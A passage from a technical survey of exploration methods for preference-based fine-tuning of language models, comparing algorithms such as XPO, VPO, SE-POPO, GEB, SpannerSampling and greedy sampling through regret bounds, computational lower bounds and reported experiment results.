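Their example for VPO has one response with reward 1 and two with reward 0. The reference policy gives each response a third of the time, so coverage is good. The calibration policy gives the best response more than half the time, so VPO mainly measures the other two against it. VPO draws both responses in a pair from its current policy, and the first pair leaves out the best response with probability 4/9. In that case, the best response's reward relative to the others is completely uncertain, and VPO resolves the uncertainty in favour of the two bad responses. The next policy almost always draws those two,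 and comparing them gives no information about how they compare with the best one.

Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, VPO stays at least ½ below the best policy for about ½ exp(R_max/β) rounds. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

XPO and SELM avoid this problem by drawing one of the two responses from the reference policy, but that policy may rarely produce responses good enough for a useful comparison. In Li and Yan's second example, three responses have rewards 0, R_max − 2 and R_max, and the reference policy produces each of the two good ones with probability 1/M. For R_max = 10, the good responses beat the bad one 99.97% and 99.995% of the time. If each were compared with the bad one 10,000 times, they would lose about 3.4 and 0.5 times on average, which makes them hard to tell apart. In a direct comparison, the better one would win 88% of the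 time.

The lower bound covers the first min{M, e^(R_max)/2} rounds, or 10,000 rounds when M = 10,000 and R_max = 10. It guarantees only a shortfall of at least 0.01, with probability at least 1/64. This minimum applies to every β up to 1, and the actual shortfall can be much larger. With β = 0.1, a policy that cannot distinguish the two good responses and chooses each half the time is about 0.93 below the best policy.

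Li and Yan's remedy is to compare responses from the current policy and the previous one, as RPO does, and to update the calibration policy in every round. The opponent then improves as the policy does. They prove regret of order

M^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

times a polynomial in R_max and the number of possible responses. For β = 0.1, the exponent of T is 0.524, close to the usual ½, and for β = 1 it is 2/3. With M = 10,000 and β = 0.1, the factor M^β is only 2.5. Li and Yan conjecture that a slower rate in T is the unavoidable price of removing exponential factors. However, their analysis has no prompts, and the bound contains the square of the number of responses. It is therefore meaningless for a language model with 10^500 responses.

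### Removing the exponential dependence on the reward range

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind PbOP) traces the factor e^(R_max) to the same cause. Existing proofs first bound the error in predicted win probabilities. To get the error in rewards, they then divide by the slope of the logistic curve, which is close to zero against a much weaker opponent.

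The SE-POPO algorithm runs in about R_max stages. In each stage, a fixed policy called the sampler supplies the second response in every comparison, and the policy trained in that stage becomes the next sampler. Even when the sampler is poor, a policy that beats it nearly as often as the best policy would must earn more reward than the sampler by at least a constant amount. After about R_max stages, the sampler is therefore good enough for comparisons with it to be informative.

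The bonus also changes. Instead of an optimistic value, SE-POPO adds an optimistic estimate of how often the new policy would beat the sampler. Chen and colleagues prove that order

d · R_max⁷ · log N / ε²

comparisons are enough, up to logarithms, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. For R_max = 10, the factor R_max⁷ is 10 million, compared with 2 × 10¹⁷ in XPO's bound. So the exponential dependence came from the choice of opponent and isn't an unavoidable feature of the Bradley–Terry model.

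The two bounds rest on different assumptions. SE-POPO's main theorem assumes that the win probability is linear in d features of the pair of responses. If the reward is linear in some features, the logistic curve generally makes the win probability nonlinear in them, so the d in one bound can't be substituted for the d in the other. The theorem also requires the KL penalty β to shrink faster than 1/√T, which for a million rounds means a value well below 0.001.

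Chen and colleagues did not run the algorithm in the theorem. Its bonus requires fresh responses from the policy during every update, which they found extremely slow. They kept only the part that depends on the sampler's responses y′:

α E[σ(−β log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)))].

The algorithm maximises this term, so it lowers the probability of the sampler's responses, much as XPO does for the reference responses. Unlike in XPO, this effect fades once a response is unlikely enough, because σ never exceeds 1. The change provably has little effect on the bound when β is very small.

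### A bonus that the KL penalty cancels

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the theory behind these bonuses fails to produce optimism. They take the bonus to be the highest KL-regularised value that a reward allows, and prove that adding it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. This happens because of the free constant described above, since raising all rewards equally increases the bonus without affecting the policy.

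Replacing the KL divergence with some other penalties gives a worse result. With the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the new policy's, the bonus reduces to the average of log π(y|x) over reference responses. This is XPO's term with the opposite sign, and maximising it pulls the policy back towards the reference policy.

The result for the ordinary KL penalty is correct, but it omits VPO's requirement that rewards average zero over the calibration policy. That requirement removes the free constant, so the lemma does not apply to VPO as Cen and colleagues define it. Li and colleagues accept that the bonuses VPO, XPO and SELM use in practice encourage exploration, and treat them as special cases of their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB).

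GEB requires an exploration bonus to raise a response's probability more strongly the less often earlier policies gave it. In practice, the reference policy's probability stands in for that history. With the KL penalty, one bonus that meets this requirement subtracts the average of π(y|x) over reference responses. The requirement doesn't measure uncertainty directly, so a response that the reference policy rarely gives would count as unexplored even if people had already rejected it repeatedly. GEB's theorem shows that its bonus meets the requirement, but does not bound regret or the number of comparisons.

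### Separating the explorer from the final policy

Jia (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, uses one policy to explore and another to collect reward. In each round, the exploring policy is the one whose average features differ from those of the previous main policy in the most uncertain direction. People compare a response from each. The algorithm then picks the main policy by solving

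max over π of min over r of [J(π, r) − J(π_prev, r)],

where r ranges over the confidence set and J(π, r) is the expected reward. This is pessimism: the new policy must improve on the previous one even under the least favourable plausible reward.

For linear rewards on whole responses, Jia proves an upper bound on regret of order κd√T, and a lower bound of order d√T for any algorithm. When each of H tokens has its own linear reward, the upper bound is κdH^(3/2)√T and the lower bound is dH√T. For responses of 100 tokens, these differ by a factor of 10κ.

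However, choosing the exploring policy requires maximising ‖φ(π) − φ(π_prev)‖_{V_t⁻¹}, the same convex maximisation that makes UCB intractable. Jia's practical version replaces the exact search with approximate updates, and he reports that it outperformed existing preference methods on five benchmark datasets. The regret counts only the main policy, although people see responses from the exploring policy in every round, and those may be poor.

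### How much the bonus adds in experiments

To measure the effect of a bonus, an experiment has to compare it with online DPO that collects the same amount of data. Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both did this, with three rounds of data collection, models of seven to eight billion parameters and a reward model in place of human annotators. The win rates on held-out prompts, in percent, were:

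| Method | Llama-3-8B, Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Li and colleagues | Mistral, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 72.4 | 73.1 | 78.4 |
| XPO | 73.0 | 72.4 | 79.7 |
| SELM | – | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| VPO | – | 71.6 | 78.6 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3 | – | – |
| GEB, three versions | – | 74.3–75.0 | 79.7–81.0 |

The setups differ, so only figures within a column are comparable. XPO, SELM and VPO each beat online DPO in some columns but not in others, and the gap is never more than 1.5 points. Their ranking also changes between the two models, which suggests that much of the difference is noise. GEB beats online DPO by at least 1.2 points in both columns, but its lead over the best older bonus is small, and on Mistral one version of GEB only ties with XPO.

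Repeated data collection improved results much more than the exploration bonuses did. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, online DPO, which does not explore deliberately, rose 10 points, from 62.4% after the first round to 66.6% after the second and 72.4% after the third. After the third round, the bonuses had added only 0.6 points for XPO and 1.0 for SE-POPO. Each round brought new labels as well as responses from a better policy, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of fresh responses. Asghari and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared online and offline training.

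The choice of opponent affected the results even without an exploration bonus. Chen and colleagues ran DPO with both responses from the current policy, and then with one from the reference policy. After the third round, the first version had a win rate of 91.2% against the initial model, and the second had 89.4%. This supports their argument about weak opponents, although XPO's theory relies on a fixed opponent such as the reference policy.

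The differences were larger on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model judges the answers and scores are corrected for length. Online DPO scored 36.1, XPO 38.2 and SE-POPO 40.1. The correction matters because both exploring methods wrote answers about 4% longer than DPO's. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the bonus, which lowers the probability of existing responses and so tends to favour longer ones. In Li and colleagues' experiments on the same benchmark, online DPO scored 25.7 and the three versions of GEB scored between 24.9 and 28.3, so one version did worse than training without a bonus.

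Li and colleagues also found that policies trained with GEB gave more responses that the reference policy rarely gives, as intended. But the wording was hardly more varied than with DPO. Distinct two-word sequences made up 26.9% to 27.4% of the text with GEB and 27.0% with DPO.

The theory predicts a larger benefit when good responses are rare, and the strongest evidence for a bonus comes from such a case. Li and colleagues took about 17,000 mathematics problems and removed some 5,000 that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts. They trained on the rest with an automatic checker instead of a reward model. They then counted a test problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was correct:

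| Test | DPO | GEB, three versions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 92.8–93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6–65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2–29.5% |

All three versions achieved these gains of 3 to 8 points, which are larger than those in the chat experiments. However, allowing 16 attempts favours a policy that spreads its probability over many approaches, even if a single attempt is no more likely to succeed. GEB's implementation also applies its bonus only to rejected responses, to avoid lowering the probability of preferred ones. Some of the benefit may therefore come from lowering the probability of known wrong answers more than DPO already does.

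The evidence for XPO itself is weaker. The first version of Xie and colleagues' paper, from May 2024, reported a proof-of-concept experiment in which XPO matched DPO variants with significantly less preference data. The ICLR 2025 version describes its focus as purely theoretical. In the summarisation tests by Liu and colleagues, XPO's small advantage over passive exploration disappeared with the largest model.

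## How much computation must any exploring algorithm spend on a language model?

XPO's loss is difficult to minimise. Foster and colleagues asked more broadly how much computation any algorithm needs to explore well with few labels, whatever loss it uses. The amount depends on the coverage coefficient C_cov. If the reference policy rarely gives good responses, every algorithm in their framework needs a lot of computation, even if it needs hardly any labels.

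### Counting draws from the model

In this framework, the learner knows the prompts, the set of possible responses and the permitted weight vectors θ. It does not know the reference policy or the features, which it can learn about only by drawing responses. Each draw returns a response and its d features. A weak sampling oracle draws from the reference policy π_ref, while a strong one draws from the linear softmax policy π_θ for any θ the learner chooses. This policy tilts π_ref towards responses with higher reward ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩. The algorithms of Foster and colleagues need only the weak oracle, but their lower bounds apply even to learners with the strong one.

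T_comp is the number of draws, and T_data is the number of requests for feedback. A program takes at least one step for each draw, so a lower bound on T_comp is also a lower bound on running time. Because T_comp excludes calculations between draws, a lower bound on it holds however fast the computer is and doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

Foster and colleagues mostly study numerical scores, such as those from a proof checker, rather than comparisons. To learn from comparisons, their algorithm only has to replace least squares with logistic regression. The number of comparisons it needs then includes a factor exponential in R_max, the range of the rewards, as in the bound for XPO. The lower bounds also apply to learning from comparisons. In the hard instances the scores contain no noise, so an algorithm that has them can simulate comparisons by sampling from the Bradley–Terry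 model. A comparison algorithm that beat the bound would therefore yield a score-based algorithm that also beat it.

### One hidden response

The hard instance has a single prompt. The reference policy almost always gives an ordinary response A, and gives a hidden response B with probability e^(−1/(2β)). B has reward 1, and its feature vector is a random unit vector θ*. Every other response has reward 0 and a feature vector of zeros.

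With β = 0.05, the reference policy gives B about once in 22,000 draws. The best policy gives it 99.995% of the time, so C_cov is about 22,000. The best policy's value after the KL penalty is 0.5, so a learner that never finds B falls short by at least 0.5.

A learner with the strong oracle can try to make B more likely by guessing θ, which multiplies B's odds by exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β). With 8,000 features, a random unit vector typically has an inner product of about 0.01 with θ*, which changes B's odds by about 25%. B would appear in half of all draws if the inner product were 0.5, but the chance that a random guess reaches 0.5 is below 10^(−400).

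The learner can't improve its guess gradually, because every draw of A returns the same zeros whatever θ* is. Requesting scores for responses it has never drawn helps little, because each score of 0 rules out only one candidate for B. So it has to keep drawing until B appears. The learner can then read θ* from B's features and confirm with one score that B is good.

For R_max = 1 and Y possible responses, Foster and colleagues prove that any learner that gets within ¼ of the best value at least three-quarters of the time must either request at least Y/8 scores or draw at least on the order of

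min{C_cov, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2)}

responses on some problem. With 10^500 possible responses, requesting Y/8 scores is out of the question. If there are enough features, the last term no longer matters, and Foster and colleagues summarise the bound as min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)}.

The last term matters at realistic sizes. With 4,096 features, the two exponential terms are equal at β = 1/16, where both are about 3,000. Any other β makes one of them smaller. The theorem therefore can't show that a model with 4,096 features ever needs a million draws, although such a model may need that many.

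The bound also depends on how the learner can use the model. Suppose the learner could choose θ and request the response with the highest ⟨θ, φ(y)⟩. A random θ has a positive inner product with θ* half the time, and the response would then be B, so the learner would need two requests on average to find B. Much of the theory of bandits with many actions assumes an oracle like this. For language models, the oracle would have to find the highest-scoring text among all possible texts, whereas these models already generate responses by sampling. The learner in this framework also cannot see the probabilities that the model assigns to its responses, which engineers can usually read. Foster and colleagues expect lower bounds to be harder to prove when the learner can see them.

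### Draws are cheaper than labels

The lower bound for online DPO, min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)}, has the same form as the new bound but applies to the number of labels. Online DPO requests feedback on every pair it draws, so when good responses are scarce, it needs both more responses and more labels. The new bound does not rule out an algorithm that draws many responses but requests feedback on only a few.

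Labelling responses can cost far more than generating them. In the earlier one-in-a-million example, labelling online DPO's 347,000 comparisons costs about $347,000. Generating the 693,000 responses in those comparisons takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations if each response has 1,000 tokens and the model has nine billion weights. That is 35 hours on a GPU that performs 10^14 operations per second. An algorithm that identified which responses were worth labelling could avoid nearly all of the labelling cost.

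### How SpannerSampling works

SpannerSampling, Foster and colleagues' algorithm, uses features to identify informative responses. It first searches the reference policy's responses for a small set of pairs, called the spanner, that tests the directions the best policy is likely to use. It then learns from responses it draws using its reward estimate.

In the search phase, the algorithm takes one prompt at a time and draws up to T_span pairs of responses from the reference policy. For each pair it computes the feature difference x and the error bar b‖x‖_{V⁻¹}, with V built from the pairs labelled so far. It discards the pair if the error bar is at most β. Otherwise it requests scores for both responses, adds the pair to V and goes on to the next prompt. The threshold is β because an error of β in a reward changes a response's weight in the softmax policy by at most a factor of e.

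Every labelled pair multiplies the determinant of V by more than 1 + (β/b)². By the elliptical potential argument, the spanner therefore has at most on the order of d²R_max²/β² pairs, up to logarithmic factors, however many pairs the algorithm inspects. In the hidden-response problem, the algorithm would discard thousands of pairs in which both responses were A and request scores only when a pair included B.

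A longer search makes the spanner more reliable without raising this limit. Roughly, the pairs that a search of length T_span misses have probability at most 1/T_span under the reference policy. The best policy can make them at most C_cov times as likely, so T_span must be several times C_cov.

The exploration phase repeats these steps:

1. Fit θ_t to all the scores so far by least squares.
2. Take a new prompt and draw a response y′ from the reference policy.
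3. Draw a response y from a policy that tilts the reference policy towards responses with a high estimated advantage over y′. If the spanner leaves the advantage of a response too uncertain, with an error bar above β, count it as zero.
4. Request scores for y and y′.

At the end, the algorithm picks one of the policies from step 3 at random.

Counting uncertain advantages as zero, which is neither optimistic nor pessimistic, stops a wrong estimate from multiplying the probability of an untested response by an enormous factor, which would make step 3 too slow. Foster and colleagues prove that, for most prompts and most y′, the policy in step 3 multiplies no response's probability by more than 2e²C_cov, or about 15C_cov. The rule also sacrifices little reward, because the search ensures that the best policy rarely gives responses whose advantages are still uncertain.

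Step 3 uses rejection sampling, which turns draws from one distribution into draws from another. The algorithm draws responses from the reference policy until it accepts one, and it accepts each with a probability proportional to exp(advantage/β). With C_cov = 100, 10,000 exploration rounds and the constants in the proof, the algorithm takes about 250,000 draws to estimate the normalising sum Z, then about 5,900 more on average to get one accepted response.

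Older bandit algorithms also explore through a small set of representative actions. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes two such algorithms, SpannerGreedy and SpannerIGW, and reports experiments with thousands to millions of actions. Classical spanners cover every possible action, but Foster and colleagues cover only the actions the best policy is likely to take, because a learner that only samples can't find responses the reference policy almost never gives.

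### The price of the guarantee

SpannerSampling's final policy is within ε of the best, on average over the random choice at the end, after

T_data ≈ d²R_max² / (β · min{ε, β})

scores and

T_comp ≈ C_cov · (R_max²/β²) · T_data²

draws, up to logarithms. The number of scores does not depend on coverage, and the number of draws is proportional to C_cov, as the lower bound requires. The lower bound does not explain the other factors, and Foster and colleagues leave open whether they can be reduced.

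Those factors are large. With d = 10, R_max = 1, β = ε = 0.1 and C_cov = 100, the formulas give 10,000 scores and 10^12 draws, ignoring constants. With 1,000-token responses and a nine-billion-parameter model, the draws would take about 50 million hours on the GPU assumed above, more than 400 times the 113,000 GPU-hours of Olmo 3's long reinforcement-learning run. Most of the draws come from the search phase, which may inspect about C_cov · T_data pairs for every prompt. The algorithm is polynomial in C_cov and the other quantities, but nobody could run it at this scale with the settings in the proof. Those settings also depend on C_cov, which engineers don't know in advance.

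The final policy also needs rejection sampling after training, so each reply to a user takes on the order of C_cov draws from the reference policy. One remedy is to train an ordinary linear softmax policy to imitate the final policy. Foster and colleagues use such a step in one of their proofs, but their bound on the step's running time grows with the number of possible responses.

### Why a better training loss is not enough

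Foster and colleagues call an exploring algorithm proper if every response it submits for feedback is a fresh draw from some policy π_θ in the class it trains. Online DPO and XPO are proper, as is any other method that minimises a loss over linear softmax policies and submits whatever the resulting policy generates. SpannerSampling is improper because it inspects its draws before choosing which to submit, and because step 3 uses a policy outside the class.

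They prove that no proper algorithm can combine

- a number of scores polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ, where δ is the permitted probability of failure, with
- a running time polynomial in d, e^(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ,

for all problems with R_max = 1, assuming the randomised exponential time hypothesis. C_cov is at most e^(1/β) here, so good coverage alone does not rescue proper methods. SpannerSampling meets both conditions.

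The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the features. The puzzle has d switches, each set to +1 or −1, and m clauses, each listing k switches and the position each must be in. The goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Each clause becomes a response whose features are ±1/k for its switches and 0 for the others. There is also a blank response whose features are all 0, which the reference policy gives with probability 1 − e^(−1/β). The true weight vector θ* is the best setting of the switches.

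Suppose k = 10 and β = 0.01. If θ satisfies half of the clauses, π_θ gives clause responses at least a third of the time. But a random θ satisfies only about one clause in 1,000, so its policy gives a clause response about 0.1% of the time. A proper learner that starts from such settings uses nearly all its requests on the blank response, whose score is uninformative. It needs a much better θ to get useful scores, and finding one means solving the puzzle. In the proof, k grows with log d so that no polynomial number of requests is enough.

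An improper learner has an easier task because it can learn the solution from the scores instead of solving the puzzle itself. It can draw responses without requesting scores, discard the blanks and submit only clauses for scoring. Each clause's score gives one linear equation in the entries of θ*, so at most d independent equations determine every reward.

This workaround still takes a lot of computation. With β = 0.01, the reference policy gives a clause response about once in e^100 ≈ 10^43 draws. The theorem concerns how computation grows as the puzzle gets larger, not which method would finish in practice. In the proof, 1/β grows like log³ d, so e^(1/β) grows faster than any polynomial in d but far more slowly than 2^d. P ≠ NP is not enough to rule out an algorithm this slow, but the randomised exponential time hypothesis is. Under that hypothesis, even randomised algorithms need time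 exponential in n to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, with n clauses. The hypothesis is unproved and stronger than P ≠ NP.

Under this hypothesis, no polynomial-time method can minimise XPO's loss on every linear softmax problem, which answers a question Xie and colleagues left open. The proof takes its hard features from an artificial puzzle and uses a very small β, about 0.0009 for 4,096 features and k = 10. XPO's loss may be easier to minimise with the features of a real model.

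The theorem does not apply to some practical methods that use a training loss. SEA and the information-directed algorithm of Asghari and colleagues draw several responses and choose which to compare, so they are improper in this sense. They have no guarantee like SpannerSampling's, but the theorem does not rule one out.

### Exploring one token at a time

Coverage of whole responses can be poor even when coverage of single tokens is good. In the earlier example with 20 binary choices, C_cov can be about a million. But a random policy makes each choice correctly half the time, so the best policy can be at most twice as likely to make it correctly. Foster and colleagues call the largest such ratio for a single token, given the text before it, the conditional coverage coefficient, C_cond, which is at most 2 in this example.

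Their second algorithm, MultiTurnSpannerSampling (MTSS), uses this difference. It works backwards from the last token, so when it reaches an early token it already has a policy for completing the response. At each position it keeps a small set of informative partial responses, much like the spanner. People or checkers still score only complete responses. MTSS must also be able to return to any partial response and resample the next token, which is easy with a language model.

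The number of scores is polynomial in the number of features, the length of the response, the size of the weights and 1/ε. The number of token draws is polynomial in C_cond and the number of scores. Neither number depends on vocabulary size, so one "token" can be a longer unit, such as a lemma in a proof. Foster and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because its dependence on the other quantities is much worse than SpannerSampling's.

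Unlike SpannerSampling, MTSS assumes that the best policy is a linear softmax policy at every token. In effect, a weighted sum of an unfinished response's features must equal the value of that response if the best policy completes it. A linear reward for whole responses does not guarantee this, because the value of an unfinished response is β times the logarithm of a sum over all its completions.

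If the reward in the 20-choice example is the share of right choices, the assumption holds with one feature per choice, because no choice affects the value of the others. If the reward is 1 only when all 20 choices are right, an early choice matters only if the later ones are right too. The features would then have to show whether every choice so far is right, and a learner with such features already knows most of what it has to learn.

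### Beyond linear policies

A linear softmax policy corresponds to a language model in which training changes only the last layer. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that the features can also stay nearly fixed when the whole network is fine-tuned. They expect SpannerSampling to extend fairly easily to classes with a bounded eluder dimension, but consider transformers an open problem. The lower bounds also apply to any richer class that contains all linear softmax policies, because an algorithm that works for such a class must also solve the hard instances.

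*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) tests a related idea on real networks by comparing exploration based on the model's internal representations with random sampling from the base model, before any reinforcement learning. It argues that deliberate exploration is essential for finding truly new behaviour, but acknowledges that nobody knows which exploration techniques from older deep reinforcement learning will work with modern language models.

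### Measuring coverage in real models

Experiments usually measure coverage by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt contributes 1 − (1 − p)^k (*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, 2026).

Pass@k is closely related to C_cov when answers are either right or wrong. If the base model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the best policy multiplies the probability of every right answer by e^(1/β)/(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)), which is close to 1/p when β is small. For p = 1/1,000 and β = 0.1, it is 957. But C_cov depends on the worst prompt, while pass@k averages over problems. One problem with p = 10⁻⁶ can raise C_cov to about a million, yet it changes pass@k on a set of 1,000 problems by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also treats pass@k as a useful but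 imperfect measure of which solutions a model can reach.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) varied coverage by using supervised training to make a target string more or less likely before reinforcement learning began. When only the complete target earned a reward, the models that rarely produced it failed to learn, including the unmodified Qwen3-8B base model. On a mathematical task, a model first trained on the correct derivation reached about 85% exact matches, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%. These results fit the lower bound for passive methods, but the experiments didn't test whether a deliberate search through many unlabelled draws would have succeeded.

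Training also changes coverage for any later round. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) counted the questions that models solved before and after reinforcement learning, drawing 1,024 responses per question from its Qwen models. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the count rose from 23 to 25 of 30 for Qwen after training on mathematics, but fell from 20 to 18 for Gemma. On 377 programming problems, Qwen solved 238 before training on mathematics and code and 228 after, as it stopped solving 22 problems and began solving 12 others.

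Some of these changes may be luck. If a model solves a question once in 1,024 attempts on average, 1,024 attempts have a 37% chance of producing no correct response. The paper reports sampled success rates of about 1 in 1,024.

A limit on response length can also make a model's coverage look poor. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) reports that training with DAPO, a policy-gradient method, lowered pass@256 from 51.2% to 48.3% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and raised it from 63.3% to 64.2% for one with 4 billion. But 21.6% of the larger model's responses exceeded the length limit before training, compared with 1.2% afterwards. Before training, adding instructions about how to approach a problem raised the smaller model's pass@256 to 54.4% and lowered the larger model's to 55.8%. The coverage available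 to an exploring algorithm therefore depends on the prompt and the length limit as well as the model's weights.

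## Does the KL penalty remove the need for exploration?

The lower bounds in the last three sections use a reference policy that almost never gives the good response and a KL penalty weak enough for the best policy to give it often. A strong penalty keeps the best policy close to the reference policy, so ordinary sampling already produces most of the responses the best policy would give. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under such a penalty, an algorithm with no exploration bonus or confidence set has regret that grows only like log T.

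Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

1. Take a prompt and draw one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. Ask a person which is better.
3. Among all the candidate reward functions, find the one, R̂, that makes the answers so far most likely.
4. Make the next policy the best one for R̂ under the KL-regularised objective, which gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(ηR̂(x, y)).

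The method is called greedy sampling because it treats the estimated reward as the true reward. The policy is still random, so it doesn't always give the response with the highest estimated reward. By DPO's formula, fitting the reward and fitting the policy are the same problem here, so greedy sampling amounts to XPO without its bonus.

### Every candidate stays near the reference policy

Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then exp(ηR(x, y)) lies between 1 and e^η, and so does its average Z(x) over the reference policy's responses. For every candidate reward function R, the best policy π_R therefore satisfies

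e^(−η) ≤ π_R(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ e^η.

The upper limit is about 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. If some candidate policy gives a response 10% of the time, the reference policy must give it at least 3.7% of the time when β = 1. When β = 0.1, the reference policy may give it as rarely as once in 220,000 draws.

Without a KL penalty there is no such limit. The best policy can give the same response every time, however rare that response is under the reference policy.

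### Why the regret grows like log T

Early analyses of the KL-regularised objective found that it needed about 1/ε² comparisons, the same as ordinary reward maximisation. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, showed that the penalty allows a faster rate. For small ε, they need on the order of η/ε samples, and they prove a lower bound of order

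min{η/ε, 1/ε²} · log N,

where N measures the size of the reward class. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, η/ε is 10,000, while 1/ε² is a million. Their algorithm samples in two stages without an exploration bonus, but its guarantee requires a reference policy that tests every way in which the candidate rewards can differ. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaced this condition with optimism and obtained regret that is logarithmic in T.

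The faster rates come from the shape of the objective. A policy's shortfall under J_β is exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*), which is flat around its minimum, so a small error in the policy lowers J_β very little.

Suppose response A is better than B by 0.05, and the reference policy chooses each half the time. The estimate is off by 0.1, so B looks better by 0.05. Without a KL penalty, the learner always chooses B and loses 0.05 per round. With β = 1, it chooses A 48.75% of the time instead of the optimal 51.25%, and loses only 0.00125. If A's advantage and the error are both ten times smaller, the loss is ten times smaller without the penalty and 100 times smaller with it.

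In general, the shortfall of the greedy policy is at most

η · E[(R̂(x, y) − R*(x, y))²],

where R* is the true reward and the average is over responses from a policy π′ that is optimal for some reward between R̂ and R*. After t comparisons, the error is typically of order 1/√t and its square of order 1/t. Over a million rounds, the terms 1/√t add up to about 2,000, but the terms 1/t add up to about 14.

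In the elliptical potential argument for linear rewards, too, the √T enters only when the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality converts a bound on the sum of squared lengths into a bound on the sum of lengths. In the earlier example with 10 features and a million rounds, the squared weighted lengths add up to at most 230, and the weighted lengths themselves to at most about 15,000. An analysis of the KL-regularised objective can use the bound on the squares directly and so avoid the √T.

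### What takes the place of optimism

The inequality involves the estimate's error on responses from π′, but the learner has never collected data from π′. The estimate could be accurate on the responses people have compared and wrong on those π′ is likely to produce.

Optimism solves this by making every estimate too high. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* proves that the error bound is then largest under the optimistic policy. The learner runs that policy, so it collects data where it matters for the bound.

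Wu and colleagues use the bounded ratio instead. The probabilities that any two candidate policies assign to a response differ by at most a factor of e^(2η), so the average squared error under π′ is at most e^(2η) times the average under the policy the learner ran. Adding a constant to all rewards does not affect comparisons, so the proof measures each error relative to the average error on the reference policy's responses. This is why the second response in each pair comes from the reference policy.

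Their theorem for the Bradley–Terry model states regret of order

e^η · d_E · log(NT/δ),

where d_E is the eluder dimension, N the number of candidate reward functions and δ the permitted probability of failure. The theorem focuses on the dependence on T, and the proof in the appendix gives a larger factor, 4η · e^(2η+1), in place of e^η.

That difference matters when β is small. The shortfall in one round is at most 2, so the bound is uninformative until it falls below 2T. With d_E = 10, N = 2^100, δ = 0.05 and the appendix's constants, this takes about 33,000 comparisons for β = 1 and about 27 trillion for β = 0.1.

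Assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1 also limits how clear people's preferences can be. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even the best possible response beats the worst only 73% of the time. If rewards range up to R_max, R_max/β replaces η in the ratio, and the factor κ returns because the logistic curve has flat parts. With R_max = 10, a penalty of β = 1 allows the same ratio of 22,000 as β = 0.1 does when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

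### Doing without the eluder dimension

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, a different group from the one behind P2R, analyse the same algorithm and remove d_E from the bound. For Bradley–Terry comparisons, they prove regret of order

η · e^(2η) · log T · log(NT/δ).

Their argument starts from the fact that all the policies used so far are within a factor e^(2η) of π′, so every past round tests the estimate on the responses that π′ would give. The fitted reward's total squared error over the past t − 1 rounds is of order log(NT/δ). Its average squared error under π′ is therefore at most of order e^(2η) · log(NT/δ)/(t − 1), and summing this over all rounds gives the factor log T.

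Wang and colleagues also analyse an optimistic algorithm for comparisons, whose regret is at most of order

min{η · d_E, √(d_E · T)},

up to logarithms. It has no exponential factor, but it depends on the eluder dimension. Ignoring constants, greedy sampling has the better bound when e^(2η) · log T is below d_E. Over a million rounds, this requires an eluder dimension of more than about 100 for β = 1, 750 for β = 0.5 and 6.7 billion for β = 0.1.

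### A strong penalty leaves less to discover

Greedy sampling works partly because a strong penalty makes it less valuable to discover a high-reward response. Suppose a reference policy chooses uniformly among 1,000 responses, one with reward 1 and the rest with reward 0. The class of such reward functions has eluder dimension 999, as in the earlier example.

With β = 1, the best policy has zero regret even though it gives the good response only 0.27% of the time and a response with reward 0 otherwise. A learner that keeps the reference policy loses just 0.0007 per round. It doesn't need to search for the good response, because under this KL penalty even the best policy rarely gives it.

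A developer who wants the good response 90% of the time has to lower β to about 0.11. At that value, e^η is about 9,000 and e^(2η) is about 81 million. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note more generally, in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, that an algorithm with logarithmic KL-regularised regret may not have optimal regret in the ordinary sense.

Kang instead judges greedy sampling by the reward of the response that the fitted model ranks first. By this measure, the total regret stays below a constant however long the algorithm runs. The proof assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that, under every candidate, the best response's reward exceeds all others by at least a fixed margin. Once the model ranks the right response first for every prompt, remaining errors in its reward estimates add no regret.

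However, the constant depends exponentially on η. For pairs of responses with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound can grow like e^(8η), which is about 3,000 for β = 1 and 5 × 10³⁴ for β = 0.1. Using the model in this way also requires finding its top-ranked response. When the policy is a language model, this means searching through all possible texts.

### Is the exponential factor necessary?

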